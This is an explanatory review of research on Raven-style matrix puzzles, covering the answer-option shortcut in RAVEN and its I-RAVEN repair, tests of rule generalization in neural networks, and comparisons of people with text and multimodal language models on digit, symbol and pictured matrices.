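RAVEN puzzles have an average of 6.29 rules, compared with 1.37 in DeepMind's puzzles. The RAVEN average matches a count of four rules for each part of a panel, with one each for type, size and colour, and one for number or position. Three of the seven layouts have one part and the other four have two, which gives (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7 = 6.29. This count includes rules that keep an attribute constant, and rules on number or position in layouts where neither can change, so solvers have fewer than 6.29 rules to work out on average.

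### A clue in the answer options

A simple program solved every RAVEN puzzle when given exact descriptions of the panels and a list of the rules. It counted how many rules each option satisfied. Networks had to learn from pictures, and the best one Zhang and colleagues tested solved 59.6% of the puzzles. A later network called CoPINet, which contrasts the answer options with one another, solved 91.4%, well above the students, but it could have done this without learning any of the rules.

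To make a wrong option, Zhang and colleagues changed one attribute of the right answer. Suppose a puzzle has these options:

| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | circle | medium | dark |
| 2 | square | large | dark |
| 3 | square | medium | light |
| 4 | triangle | medium | dark |
| 5 | square | medium | dark |
| 6 | square | small | dark |
| 7 | square | medium | grey |
| 8 | pentagon | medium | dark |

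Five options are squares, six are medium and six are dark, while no other value appears more than once. Only option 5 combines the three common values, so it must be the original that the program altered to make the others. Some of Raven's own items have a similar weakness, but a person solves only a few dozen of them. A network trains on 42,000 RAVEN puzzles and gets feedback on every one, so it has many chances to discover the clue.

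Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected results for networks given only the answer options and for networks given the whole puzzle. I-RAVEN is the repaired version of RAVEN.

| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, options only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| ResNet, whole puzzle | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| CoPINet, options only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| CoPINet, whole puzzle | 91.4% | 46.1% |

On the original puzzles, both networks did better when they could not see the grid. On the repaired puzzles, their scores without the grid fell to about 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing, and CoPINet's score with the grid fell by half.

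A network can use the clue only if it compares the options with one another. *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2020) presented SCL, a network that scores each option separately, as DeepMind's WReN does. On the original RAVEN puzzles, SCL's score fell from 91.6% to 12.2% when the researchers hid the grid, while CoPINet's rose to 95.0%.

The clue also made some networks seem good at applying what they had learned to new layouts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*, trained networks on the 2×2 grid alone and tested them on all seven layouts. CoPINet scored 53.0% on RAVEN but 22.8% on I-RAVEN. Their own program, PrAE, scored 65.0% and 77.0%. PrAE starts with definitions of the rules, estimates which rule each attribute follows, predicts the missing panel, and then looks for the closest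 option.

### How the attribute bisection tree removes the clue

Hu and colleagues generate the options for I-RAVEN with an attribute bisection tree. The tree starts with the right answer and branches three times. Each time, the program picks an attribute and a new value for it, then adds a copy of every existing option with the attribute set to that value.

| Step | Options added | Total |
|---|---|---|
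| Start | medium dark square | 1 |
| Change the shape | medium dark circle | 2 |
| Change the size | large dark square, large dark circle | 4 |
| Change the shade | light versions of all four | 8 |

Half of the final options are squares and half are circles. The sizes and shades are also split equally, so choosing the most common values no longer works. Every option differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes and from one in all three, so these differences don't single out the right answer. Another repair, RAVEN-FAIR, was less complete. Małkiński and Mańdziuk note that a context-blind ResNet still scores 17.2% on it.

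The new options make the puzzles slightly easier for solvers who find only some of the rules. In the original example, someone who knows that the answer is dark still has six options, and someone who knows that it is dark and medium has four. With the bisection tree, the first person has four options and the second has two. This may be why several programs that did not use the clue scored higher on I-RAVEN. PrAE was one of them, and WReN rose from 14.7% to 23.8% and SCL from 91.6% to 95.0%.

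The students took the original RAVEN, so their 84.4% is not quite comparable with a network's score on I-RAVEN. They may have benefited from the clue in the answer options, or lost points because every wrong option was a near miss.

### Leaving a rule out of training

I-RAVEN removes the clue, but its test puzzles still use the same rules as its training puzzles. In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) trained networks on I-RAVEN puzzles that contained no progressions. In a second experiment, Li also removed the puzzles that contained arithmetic. Li then tested the networks separately on the rules used in training and on the omitted rules.

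Two of the networks, CoPINet and DCNet, worked from pictures. The third, a Transformer sequence model, received each panel as text and generated a description of the missing one, so it did not have to recognise anything in a picture. A typical description gives a figure's position, followed by code numbers for its type, size, colour and angle.

| Network | Rules omitted from training | Accuracy on practised rules | Accuracy on omitted rules |
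|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | progression | 92.6% | 47.0% |
| CoPINet | progression | 58.5% | 30.3% |
| DCNet | progression | 56.9% | 36.4% |
| Sequence model | progression and arithmetic | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet | progression and arithmetic | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| DCNet | progression and arithmetic | 77.4% | 23.9% |

All three networks did much worse on rules left out of their training. This was true even of progression, which joins the fewest panels of the five relations defined earlier and which people find easy when it occurs alone. Li did not train a network on all four rules for comparison, so part of the drop could come from differences between the test puzzles, and the exact effect of leaving rules out of training is uncertain.

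The picture networks did better on practised rules when arithmetic was also left out of training. CoPINet gained 14 points and DCNet gained 20. Li attributes this to the simpler mix of remaining rules, constant and distribute three. The gains also suggest that these networks found arithmetic harder than distribute three, even though arithmetic combines two panels and distribute three combines three. The training puzzles also differed between the two experiments, so this is only indirect evidence against the idea that rules combining more panels are harder.

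It is hard to tell from the sequence model's score of 47.0% how well it could apply the progression rule. In I-RAVEN, each attribute that varies among the options splits them in half. If one of three attributes follows a progression and a network handles the other two correctly, it can narrow the choice to two options and guess right half the time. Li describes the test as containing only the omitted rule. If every attribute followed a progression, the model could not use familiar rules to narrow the choice, and 47.0% would show that it had carried over a good deal from other rules.

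### Why 97% of the tokens can give 45% of the answers

Li also measured how many tokens, the small units of text the model writes, were correct. On Center puzzles with the progression rule left out of training, the sequence model got 96.9% of tokens right but chose the right option only 45.3% of the time.

The options often differ in just one or two tokens, so a single mistake can point to a wrong option. Li's sample description has 17 tokens if brackets and commas count. Suppose that 55% of the model's descriptions contain one wrong token and the rest contain none. The share of wrong tokens is then

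0.55 × 1/17 ≈ 3.2%

so about 97% of tokens are right, but only 45% of descriptions are. Most of the correct tokens take no reasoning, because the punctuation is always the same and the figure is always in the center. The hard part may be a single number, such as the size code.

In more crowded layouts, token accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. On the 3×3 grid, only 66.3% of tokens were right, yet the model chose the right option in 44.7% of puzzles, almost as often as in the Center layout. Descriptions of a grid include details that the rules leave open. If only the number of figures matters, for example, the model can get their positions wrong and still choose the right option.

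### Carrying a rule over to a new attribute

Wu and colleagues also tried a milder test than leaving out a whole rule. They removed a single pairing of a rule and an attribute from training, such as progression on colour. The networks still trained on progression with other attributes and on other rules with colour. Across nine such pairings, SCL averaged 90.0% and CoPINet 34.7%.

SCL's design probably helped. It splits its description of the panels into groups of numbers that can stand for attributes, and uses the same small network to look for relations in every group, so a check for progression learned from sizes can also work on colours. Averaged over type, size and colour, SCL's accuracy was 88.7% when the pairing left out of training involved constant, 91.2% for progression and 90.0% for distribute three. So distribute three, which joins three panels, was almost as easy to carry over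 as progression, which needs only a known step.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk made the task harder in A-I-RAVEN, a collection of ten held-out tests. Four tests each target one attribute, with number and position treated together. That attribute stays constant along every row in training, then follows progression, arithmetic or distribute three in the test. Training still includes all the rules on the other attributes. Three more tests do the same with two attributes at once.

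SCL had the highest average of the 13 networks in the original study. PoNG, a newer network from Małkiński and Mańdziuk's *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (2025), did better on six of the seven tests.

| Held-out attributes | SCL | PoNG |
|---|---|---|
| None (I-RAVEN) | 83.4% | 95.9% |
| Colour | 65.1% | 80.3% |
| Position and number | 76.7% | 79.3% |
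| Size | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Type | 49.5% | 59.4% |
| Colour and size | 40.8% | 44.7% |
| Colour and type | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| Size and type | 33.5% | 32.1% |

SCL's 83.4% on I-RAVEN is lower than the 95.0% that Wu and colleagues reported, probably because Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained every network with the same standard settings instead of tuning each one.

These scores should be compared with a baseline higher than 12.5%. A solver who ignored the held-out attribute but got everything else right would be correct about half the time with one attribute held out, and about a quarter of the time with two. PoNG's 80.3% on colour is well above half, so it did transfer rules to colour. SCL's 49.5% on type is no better than a solver would score by ignoring shape. Neither network scored much above the baseline when type was one of two held-out attributes.

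The position scores are inflated because four of the seven layouts leave no room for number or position to vary, and networks scored close to 100% on those layouts. If PoNG solved all the puzzles in these four, its average on the other three would be about 52%.

Type may be the hardest attribute because its order (triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon, circle) is partly a convention, whereas people can see directly that one square is larger or darker than another. Training only on rows where the shape stays constant doesn't require a network to learn this order.

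In the remaining three tests, colour always follows a single rule other than constant in training, and one of the three other rules in the test. Colour now varies and affects the answer, so a network has to use it. PoNG scored 81.4% after training with progression on colour, 70.0% with arithmetic and 81.3% with distribute three, so none of these rules gave it a clear advantage over constant colours. SCL did better with progression (75.6%), but its results varied widely between training runs. Each score covers a different mix of test rules, so the scores cannot be used to rank the relations. Another possible obstacle is that a network learns to rely on the one rule that colour has always followed. In Wu and colleagues' milder test, colour had followed several rules in training, and SCL did much better.

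Some designs try to stop a network from tying rules to particular attributes or figures. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) describes a network that passes only comparisons between figures to the part that learns rules, so that this part cannot rely on what an individual figure looks like. PoNG similarly rescales its description of each panel relative to others in the same puzzle. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk removed this step, accuracy fell by 4.9 points on held-out colour and 6.9 on held-out size, but stayed the same on ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles.

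## Matrices written as text: people and language models on the same relations

DeepMind's network probably failed many puzzles about size because it could not tell the sizes apart, whatever it had learned about the rules. Researchers can remove this obstacle by writing the panels as digits or other symbols. A solver then has no figures to recognise or shades to compare, but still has to find the relation and apply it. Text also lets researchers give the same problems to people and to large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of text and that, in their early versions, could not process images.

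The two examples below come from the Digit Matrices, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) created for *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression, row 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Progression, row 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Progression, row 3 | 5 | 7 | (blank) |
| XOR, row 1 | 6 4 | 6 1 | 4 1 |
| XOR, row 2 | 6 1 | 3 6 | 1 3 |
| XOR, row 3 | 4 1 | 1 3 | (blank) |

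In the first matrix, the digits rise by two along each row, so the answer is 9. In the second, the first two panels of the top row share a 6, so XOR removes it and leaves 4 and 1. In the bottom row, XOR removes the shared 1, so the answer is 4 and 3, in either order.

### How the number matrices work

Webb and colleagues modelled the rules on picture matrices that Matzen and colleagues had generated in 2010 to resemble Raven's Standard form. Some problems use one or more rules from three types: constant, progression and consistent union. Each rule has its own place in the panel, so in a panel that reads "7 1", the 7 can belong to a progression and the 1 to a consistent union. This layout shows the solver which digits belong together, so it removes much of the work of finding correspondences, which was hard for the students in Carpenter and colleagues' study.

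The remaining problems, which Webb and colleagues call logic problems, each contain a single OR, AND or XOR relation. In half of them, matching digits stay in the same place from panel to panel. In the other half they change places, as in the XOR matrix above.

The main experiment used 32 kinds of problem: six with one rule, six with two, ten with three, and ten logic problems. Forty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, solved one problem of each kind, after instructions and one worked example. They wrote their own answer to each problem and then chose from eight options. Webb and colleagues excluded three other students who got nearly everything wrong and seemed to answer at random.

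The language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, attempted 40 problems of each kind with no instructions or examples. Webb and colleagues gave it the text of the matrix up to the start of the last panel and let it continue. To test it with answer options, they put each option in the blank and counted the one GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as its answer.

The students' error rates were close to those of 80 people who had taken the picture version of Raven's Standard form, and followed a similar pattern across one-rule, two-rule and logic problems. The two groups differed in other ways besides the test they took, but the similarity suggests that seeing the figures is not people's main difficulty.

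### Which problems students and GPT-3 found hard

GPT-3 did better than the average student on every type of problem, though the best student made no mistakes. Webb and colleagues report most of the differences as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4. When solvers wrote their own answers, GPT-3's odds were 1.88 times the students', so if a student had a 60% chance of solving a problem, GPT-3 would have about a 74% chance.

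Accuracy fell as the number of rules increased. A single odds ratio of 0.50 describes the decline from one rule to two, to three, and then to the logic problems. Because this ratio is the same for every step, it cannot show whether a logic problem with one relation was harder than a problem with three simpler rules.

The table gives three more specific effects. The last two columns show what each would do to a solver who would otherwise succeed 80% of the time.

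| Change to the problem | Odds ratio, students | Odds ratio, GPT-3 | 80% becomes, students | 80% becomes, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-rule problem includes a progression | 0.41 | 0.07 | 62% | 22% |
| A three-rule problem has one more type of rule | 0.61 | 0.25 | 71% | 50% |
| The digits in a logic problem change places | 0.52 | 0.06 | 68% | 19% |

All three changes made problems harder for both the students and GPT-3, but much more so for GPT-3. The two agreed less closely on which of the 32 kinds of problem were harder. Their accuracy across those kinds correlated at 0.39, so GPT-3's results account for about 15% of the variation in the students'. Some of the mismatch is probably chance, since the students' average for each kind comes from only 40 answers.

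The panel count predicts that progression should be the easiest of the five relations, yet problems with a progression were harder here. This is weaker evidence against the panel count than it seems, because the comparison group contained many constants. In two-rule problems without a progression, half the rules were constants and half were consistent unions. In problems with a progression, only one rule in six was a constant. The result shows that progressions are harder than a mixture of constants and consistent unions, which could be true even if consistent union were the hardest of the three.

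The third effect is easier to interpret because the relation stays the same. An OR row joins the same number of panels whether or not its digits keep their places, but a solver has to work harder to match digits that move. Fox and Mitchum similarly found that items in Raven's test were harder when matching figures differed in appearance or position. Solvers can still face this matching problem when a matrix is written as text.

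### Solving easy problems first

In a second experiment, 47 other students and GPT-3 worked through problems in order of difficulty, from one rule to five. GPT-3 could use the earlier problems and its own answers to them. Both solved problems with five rules almost as well as those with one. In the first experiment, where the order was random, accuracy was already noticeably lower on problems with three rules. Changing the order didn't change how many rules had to be held in working memory for each problem, so practice on simpler problems seems to have made the rules easier to recognise.

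Practice also caused mistakes on progressions. The one-rule problems began with constants, followed by consistent unions and then progressions. In this order, both students and GPT-3 did worse on progressions than in the first experiment. Webb and colleagues suggest that both mistook the progressions for more consistent unions. In the progression matrix above, someone expecting a consistent union might answer 3, which would repeat the top row's set, although the middle row contains a different one.

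De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the same matrices GPT-3 had received to Mixtral-8x7B, another company's model that anyone can download, and confirmed the main effects. Their replication is also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

### Few human answers on OR, AND and XOR

Because each logic problem contains a single relation, the Digit Matrices could show how hard OR, AND and XOR each are for people, but Webb and colleagues report only one combined result for the three. Each student answered six OR problems, two AND problems and two XOR problems, so there were only 80 answers each for AND and XOR. If students got about half of these right, the gap between AND and XOR would need to be around 15 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, compared with the 10-point gap for DeepMind's network.

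A separate score for OR would also be hard to interpret. The union could be in any of the three rows or columns, but the blank was always at the bottom right. So in two out of three OR problems, the solver had to infer one of the smaller sets from the union, and OR alone often doesn't determine that set.

Other studies also leave it largely unclear how much harder XOR is than OR for people when each occurs alone. The HeiQ test's human scores for AND and XOR are averages over items with different combinations of rules, and the pilot study for the text matrices in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) had only nine people per answer format.

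### Moving the blank

GPT-3 could not have memorised the Digit Matrices, because Webb and colleagues had only just created them. But a model can depend on a familiar layout even if it has never seen the specific problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with one version of the matrices in which the blank could be anywhere in the grid and another in which symbols replaced the digits.

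Lewis and Mitchell recruited 301 people online and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each person solved ten problems from a single version. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by then, so the researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People and models all wrote their own answers.

| Solver | Original matrices | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
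| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The models beat people on the original matrices but did far worse when the blank was in a different position. Their accuracy fell on one-rule, two-rule, three-rule and logic problems. People did slightly better with the blank moved, perhaps because a different group worked on those problems.

Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference. This version contained no progressions because the symbols had no order, but the models did not need digits to apply the other rules.

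The number of panels in a relation cannot explain why moving the blank mattered. If the blank in the progression matrix above were in the middle of the second row, between 1 and 5, the rule would be the same and the answer would be 3. A more likely explanation is that language models write from left to right. An answer at the end continues the text, but to fill a blank in the middle, the model has to go back and use panels on both sides of it. Lewis and Mitchell did not test this explanation.

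Lewis and Mitchell combined the logic problems in their analysis, as Webb and colleagues had, so their results do not show whether moving the blank affected OR, AND and XOR equally.

### Could the models have failed at counting?

Before these tests, the dispute was about letter strings. In a typical problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, giving "i j k m". Two pairs of researchers, including Lewis and Mitchell, had shuffled the alphabet and asked language models for the next letter in the new order, and the models did much worse than with the usual alphabet.

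Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letters, which language models did badly. They also pointed to the Digit Matrices as a new task that GPT-3 had solved and whose answers it could not have copied from its training text.

The version that Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) published under the same title supports the counting argument with a test of GPT-4. On its own, the model solved 21.7% of the shuffled-alphabet problems. When it could write and run code to find each letter's position, it did about as well as people. When the code-writing version was told not to use code, it solved only 22.5%, so the improvement came from using code. GPT-4 also correctly identified the interval between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of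 the time.

Lewis and Mitchell object that nobody needs to number the letters, because a solver can find the next letter by looking at the list. In their checks, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly in their shuffled alphabets, which suggests it had the information it needed for the simplest problems. The code also helped less with problems that required sorting letters or correcting one that was out of place.

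The counting argument is reasonable for letter strings, but it does not explain the matrix results. Webb and colleagues do not discuss the moved blank in either version of their reply. A constant or consistent union requires no more counting when the blank moves, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a sample matrix. Lewis and Mitchell's test does not show that the models lacked the rules, either. Both models still solved nearly half of the altered problems, and guessing rarely succeeds when solvers have to write the answer. The models could often use the relations but depended on the layout much more than people did.

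### Rows of ten panels

Later tests made the relations longer. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) lengthened the rows of the repaired RAVEN puzzles from three panels to ten and raised the number of possible values from about ten to as many as 1,000. They kept only the layout with one figure per panel and wrote each panel as three numbers, one for each attribute. The solver chooses from eight options.

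The four rules extend to rows of ten values in different ways. A constant repeats the same value ten times, and a progression still rises or falls by one or two at each step. Under arithmetic, the last value is the sum of the other nine, or the first value minus the next eight. For example, if the rule is addition and the first nine values are 12, 40, 7, 105, 3, 60, 22, 9 and 31, the tenth is 289. Under consistent union, each row has ten different values, which shift by one place from row to row.

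Camposampiero and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, which answered without a long written calculation. They also tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which write out many steps before answering. The table gives accuracy on whole puzzles, then on the attributes governed by arithmetic. The o3-mini results are from its high-effort setting.

| Model | 3 panels, 10 values | 10 panels, 100 values | 10 panels, 1,000 values |
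|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.2% / 73.6% | 79.6% / 25.1% | 76.6% / 8.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% / 45.0% | 73.0% / 2.6% | 74.2% / 0.4% |
| o3-mini | 92.6% / 86.1% | 82.4% / 63.5% | 80.6% / 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% / 74.8% | 84.0% / 67.7% | 82.8% / 65.8% |

GPT-4's accuracy on arithmetic fell almost to zero, but it still solved three quarters of the puzzles. One reason is that most puzzles contain no arithmetic, since size and colour each have a one in four chance of following an arithmetic rule and shape never follows one. Another is that the answer options include only two values for each attribute, so a model that cannot do the sum can guess the value and be right half the time.

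These two facts set a floor under the whole-puzzle score. Suppose a model handles all the other rules perfectly and picks the right arithmetic value with probability p. It then gets size right with probability ¾ + p/4, and the same is true of colour. Its expected accuracy on whole puzzles is

(¾ + p/4)²

If p is one half, a model that never solved a sum could still get 76.6% of the puzzles right.

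### Why 8.4% and 60.1% are hard to compare

Camposampiero and colleagues conclude from the arithmetic scores that reasoning models lost much less than the others, but the two kinds of model seem to have answered in different ways. GPT-4 and Llama-3 apparently had to write each value without seeing the options, because Llama-3 scored only 0.4%, and guessing among the options would have given about 50%. The reasoning models saw the options and gave only the number of their choice, so a random choice would contain the right arithmetic value half the time.

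The formula can put them on the same scale. If GPT-4 wrote the right value in 8.4% of cases and in effect guessed between two options in the rest, p would be 8.4% plus half of 91.6%, or 54.2%. For o3-mini, p is the reported arithmetic score.

| Model and test | Estimated p | Expected whole-puzzle accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 3 panels | 86.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4, 10 panels, 1,000 values | 54.2% | 78.4% | 76.6% |
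| o3-mini, 3 panels | 86.1% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| o3-mini, 10 panels, 1,000 values | 60.1% | 81.0% | 80.6% |

The close match between expected and actual scores supports this reading. On the common scale, GPT-4 fell by about 33 points and o3-mini by 26, so the reasoning model's advantage was fairly small. GPT-4 also had more help. Camposampiero and colleagues asked it about each attribute separately, seven times, and took the majority answer, whereas o3-mini answered each puzzle once.

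Some of o3-mini's errors may have come from reaching the token limit. It wrote an average of 19,449 tokens per puzzle in the hardest version, and the default limit was 25,000. If a model gave no readable answer, the researchers counted it as choosing the first option.

The close match also implies that the models rarely failed on the other rules. This doesn't fit the panel count well, since consistent union now joins ten panels, as arithmetic does, yet GPT-4 handled it almost perfectly. The shifted rows provide a shortcut that arithmetic lacks. If the last given value in the bottom row is 6, the solver can find a 6 in an earlier row and copy the value that follows it, which takes only a pair of neighbouring panels. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* reports tests in which the order changed more freely, and later models did badly on wide matrices of this type.

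### Irrelevant attributes and uncertain values

Written matrices usually give the solver a perfect description of every panel. To imitate less reliable vision, Camposampiero and colleagues added two complications to the version with ten panels and 1,000 values.

The first was up to ten irrelevant attributes with random values. The second was uncertainty about the values. Instead of 25, for example, a panel might give a 79% chance of 25, a 20% chance of 24 and a 1% chance of 26. The true value always had a probability above one half, so a solver could recover the original puzzle by picking the most likely value each time.

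| Version | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither complication | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |

The o3-mini results here are from its medium-effort setting. Each complication alone lowered accuracy only modestly, but together they brought both models close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. If the two effects had multiplied, o3-mini would have scored about 65% and R1 about 59%.

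Arithmetic accuracy in the combined version was 41.1% for o3-mini and 45.3% for R1. Guessing would give 50%, so these scores are no evidence that the models could still do the sums, even though arithmetic accuracy seems to hold up better there.

Camposampiero and colleagues offer two possible explanations, the length of the puzzle and a general weakness in reasoning about probabilities. Length is a serious possibility because ten extra attributes raise the number of values in the given panels from 87 to 377, and uncertainty then replaces a value with three values and three probabilities. An equally long puzzle with no uncertainty would be a useful control to show whether the probabilities themselves caused the trouble.

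Newer models have superseded all the language models in these experiments, so the scores describe only earlier systems. Camposampiero and colleagues also did not test people on the ten-panel puzzles. Most people would probably want pencil and paper to add up nine numbers, even if they saw the rule immediately.

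## Matrices shown as pictures to current AI models

Many current models accept images as well as text, so researchers can show them puzzles much as people see them. A model may fail because it misreads the figures, or because it reads them correctly but misses the rule. *VRIQ* (2026), which presents a test of visual reasoning, distinguishes perception, the ability to identify shapes, counts and positions, from reasoning, the ability to apply rules to them. It notes that existing tests usually score the two together.

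### Ten models on 140 pictured puzzles

Three researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, gave ten models matrices in both forms. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports the results as part of NeuroCognition, a benchmark that also tests working memory and mental flexibility.

The test used 140 puzzles from the original RAVEN set, 20 for each of its seven layouts. Each model received each puzzle as one image containing the grid and eight numbered options. The percentages below are averages of the published per-layout scores. The last two columns separate the three layouts with one part per panel from the four with two parts.

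| Model | Maker | All 140 | One part | Two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Alibaba | 49.3% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 40.0% | 58.3% | 26.3% |
| GLM 4.6V | Z.ai | 35.7% | 38.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 27.9% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 22.1% | 16.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22.1% | 30.0% | 16.3% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 20.7% | 28.3% | 15.0% |
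| GLM 4.5V | Z.ai | 12.9% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 10.0% | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 10.0% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

Guessing on 140 puzzles would usually give a score between 7% and 18%, so the bottom three models showed no sign of solving any of them. Even the best model scored far below the 84.4% that college students scored in Zhang and colleagues' original study.

Eight of the ten models did better on panels with one part than on panels with two. The students did almost equally well on both, averaging about 86% with one part and 84% with two.

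These low scores are surprising because the answers to the original RAVEN puzzles can be worked out from the options alone. The models either did not detect this clue or could not process the images of the options accurately enough to use it.

The models' ranking is also odd, since Qwen3-VL, whose weights anyone can download, beat GPT-5 by 21 points. RAVEN has been public since 2019, so some models may have trained on its puzzles and others not.

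### Text and pictures were different puzzles

The KAIST researchers also generated 200 matrices of letters, digits and symbols. Each has one rule for the rows and one for the columns. For example, the strings might get two characters longer with each panel in a row, while every string in a column has an even number of vowels. Solvers either chose from eight options or wrote their own string, which counted as correct if it satisfied all the rules.

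| Solver | Pictures | Text, choosing | Text, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.4% | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0% | 69.0% | 55.5% |

Models did better on text and people did better on pictures. The KAIST researchers conclude that the models' difficulty with pictures comes from the models rather than the task.

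The comparison is weaker than it looks. The human picture score, which the KAIST researchers quote as 81.4%, comes from the students in the RAVEN study, who saw only puzzles with clear figures. The text scores come from nine other people, who solved 15 puzzles in each format. With so few people, the true average for choosing an answer could plausibly be from 30% to 56%, a range that includes the scores of GPT-5 and Claude.

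The text and pictured puzzles also differ in their rules. Many of the text rules concern a property that each string has by itself, such as containing only digits or being in alphabetical order. The pictured puzzles use the arithmetic and distribute-three rules, which require combining panels. This difference could explain part of the gap between text and pictures. A cleaner test would give models the same RAVEN puzzles as images and as written descriptions.

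### Three kinds of failure

The KAIST researchers read the models' written reasoning and found three recurring problems. Models sometimes described features that were not there or chose a more elaborate pattern over a simple rule. When they wrote their own strings, they sometimes found rules that looked right but produced a string that broke the actual rules.

The researchers give XOR and joining figures together as examples of simple rules that models passed over for ideas like "symmetry grids". This is not good evidence that XOR itself is hard for the models, because neither the RAVEN puzzles nor the text puzzles have an XOR rule. The closest rule is arithmetic on positions.

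In one puzzle shown as an image, each panel contained a 3×3 grid. GPT-5 identified that all nine positions in the top-left panel were filled, inferred that the row's rule was to combine its panels, and chose the wrong option. The researchers describe the actual pattern as simple and local.

GPT-5 answered one of the text puzzles with "aeiOuEsTH", having inferred that the string needed six vowels. The rules required five lower-case vowels and four upper-case letters, but the string has four of each. The researchers present this as satisfying the rules superficially while missing the logic, but GPT-5 seems simply to have inferred a slightly wrong rule, counting vowels regardless of case.

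The researchers treat invented features as a failure of basic skills and the other two problems as failures of reasoning. They do not report how often each occurred, so the examples do not show whether the models lost more points through errors in perception or in reasoning.

They also tried adding hints to the instructions. The hints for pictures listed possible rules, including versions of all five types in the 1990 catalogue. Averaged over the ten models, the hints made no reliable difference to scores on pictures or on either kind of text puzzle. One hint was misleading because, unlike the catalogue, it described distribution of two as two values that each appear once, with the third place empty.

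The researchers conclude that the models' weakness is in abstract reasoning and not in knowing which patterns to consider. They may be right about the text puzzles, but with the pictures the models may also have misread the figures, and a list of rules would not help with that. German pupils solved more items after watching a video about the rules in two of Lösche's three experiments, but they could see the figures clearly.

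### Puzzles for gifted children in Turkey

A more recent study found larger differences between kinds of puzzle. Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, tested models on 400 puzzles from four collections. One consists of practice questions for Turkey's BİLSEM centres, which teach gifted children. The researchers translated the other three, PuzzleVQA, Visual Puzzles and MM-IQ, from English into Turkish. They put each puzzle's question, figure and options into a single image.

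The collections include matrices and many other kinds of puzzle. In one puzzle, a hexagon has six coloured segments. The two red segments contain 6 and 5, and the two green ones contain 5 and 6. One orange segment contains 9 and the other is blank. The two numbers in each colour add up to 11, so the missing number is 2. A solver has to see the colours and numbers correctly and think of adding the pairs.

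The table gives scores for three of the collections and the reported overall score. The human figures are earlier averages for each collection. People averaged 51% on MM-IQ, the hardest collection.

| Solver | PuzzleVQA | BİLSEM | Visual Puzzles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | – | 75% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 64% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 60% | 28% | 51% |
| Gemma3-12B | 28% | 28% | 22% | 26% |
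| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 24% | 16% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 72% | 26.7% | 22% | 48.8% |

The last row shows a small model after training on worked solutions to PuzzleVQA and MM-IQ puzzles. Sule and colleagues say that its overall score nearly doubled and that this demonstrates real learning of logical deduction. But the untrained model's overall score of 24.7% is the average of the three columns shown, and the same average for the trained model would be 40.2%, so the two overall scores do not seem to have been calculated the same way. Most of the gain in these columns is on PuzzleVQA, which the model had trained on. It gained only three and six points on the two collections it had not trained on. Earlier networks showed the same weakness when researchers tested them on rules or attributes left out of training.

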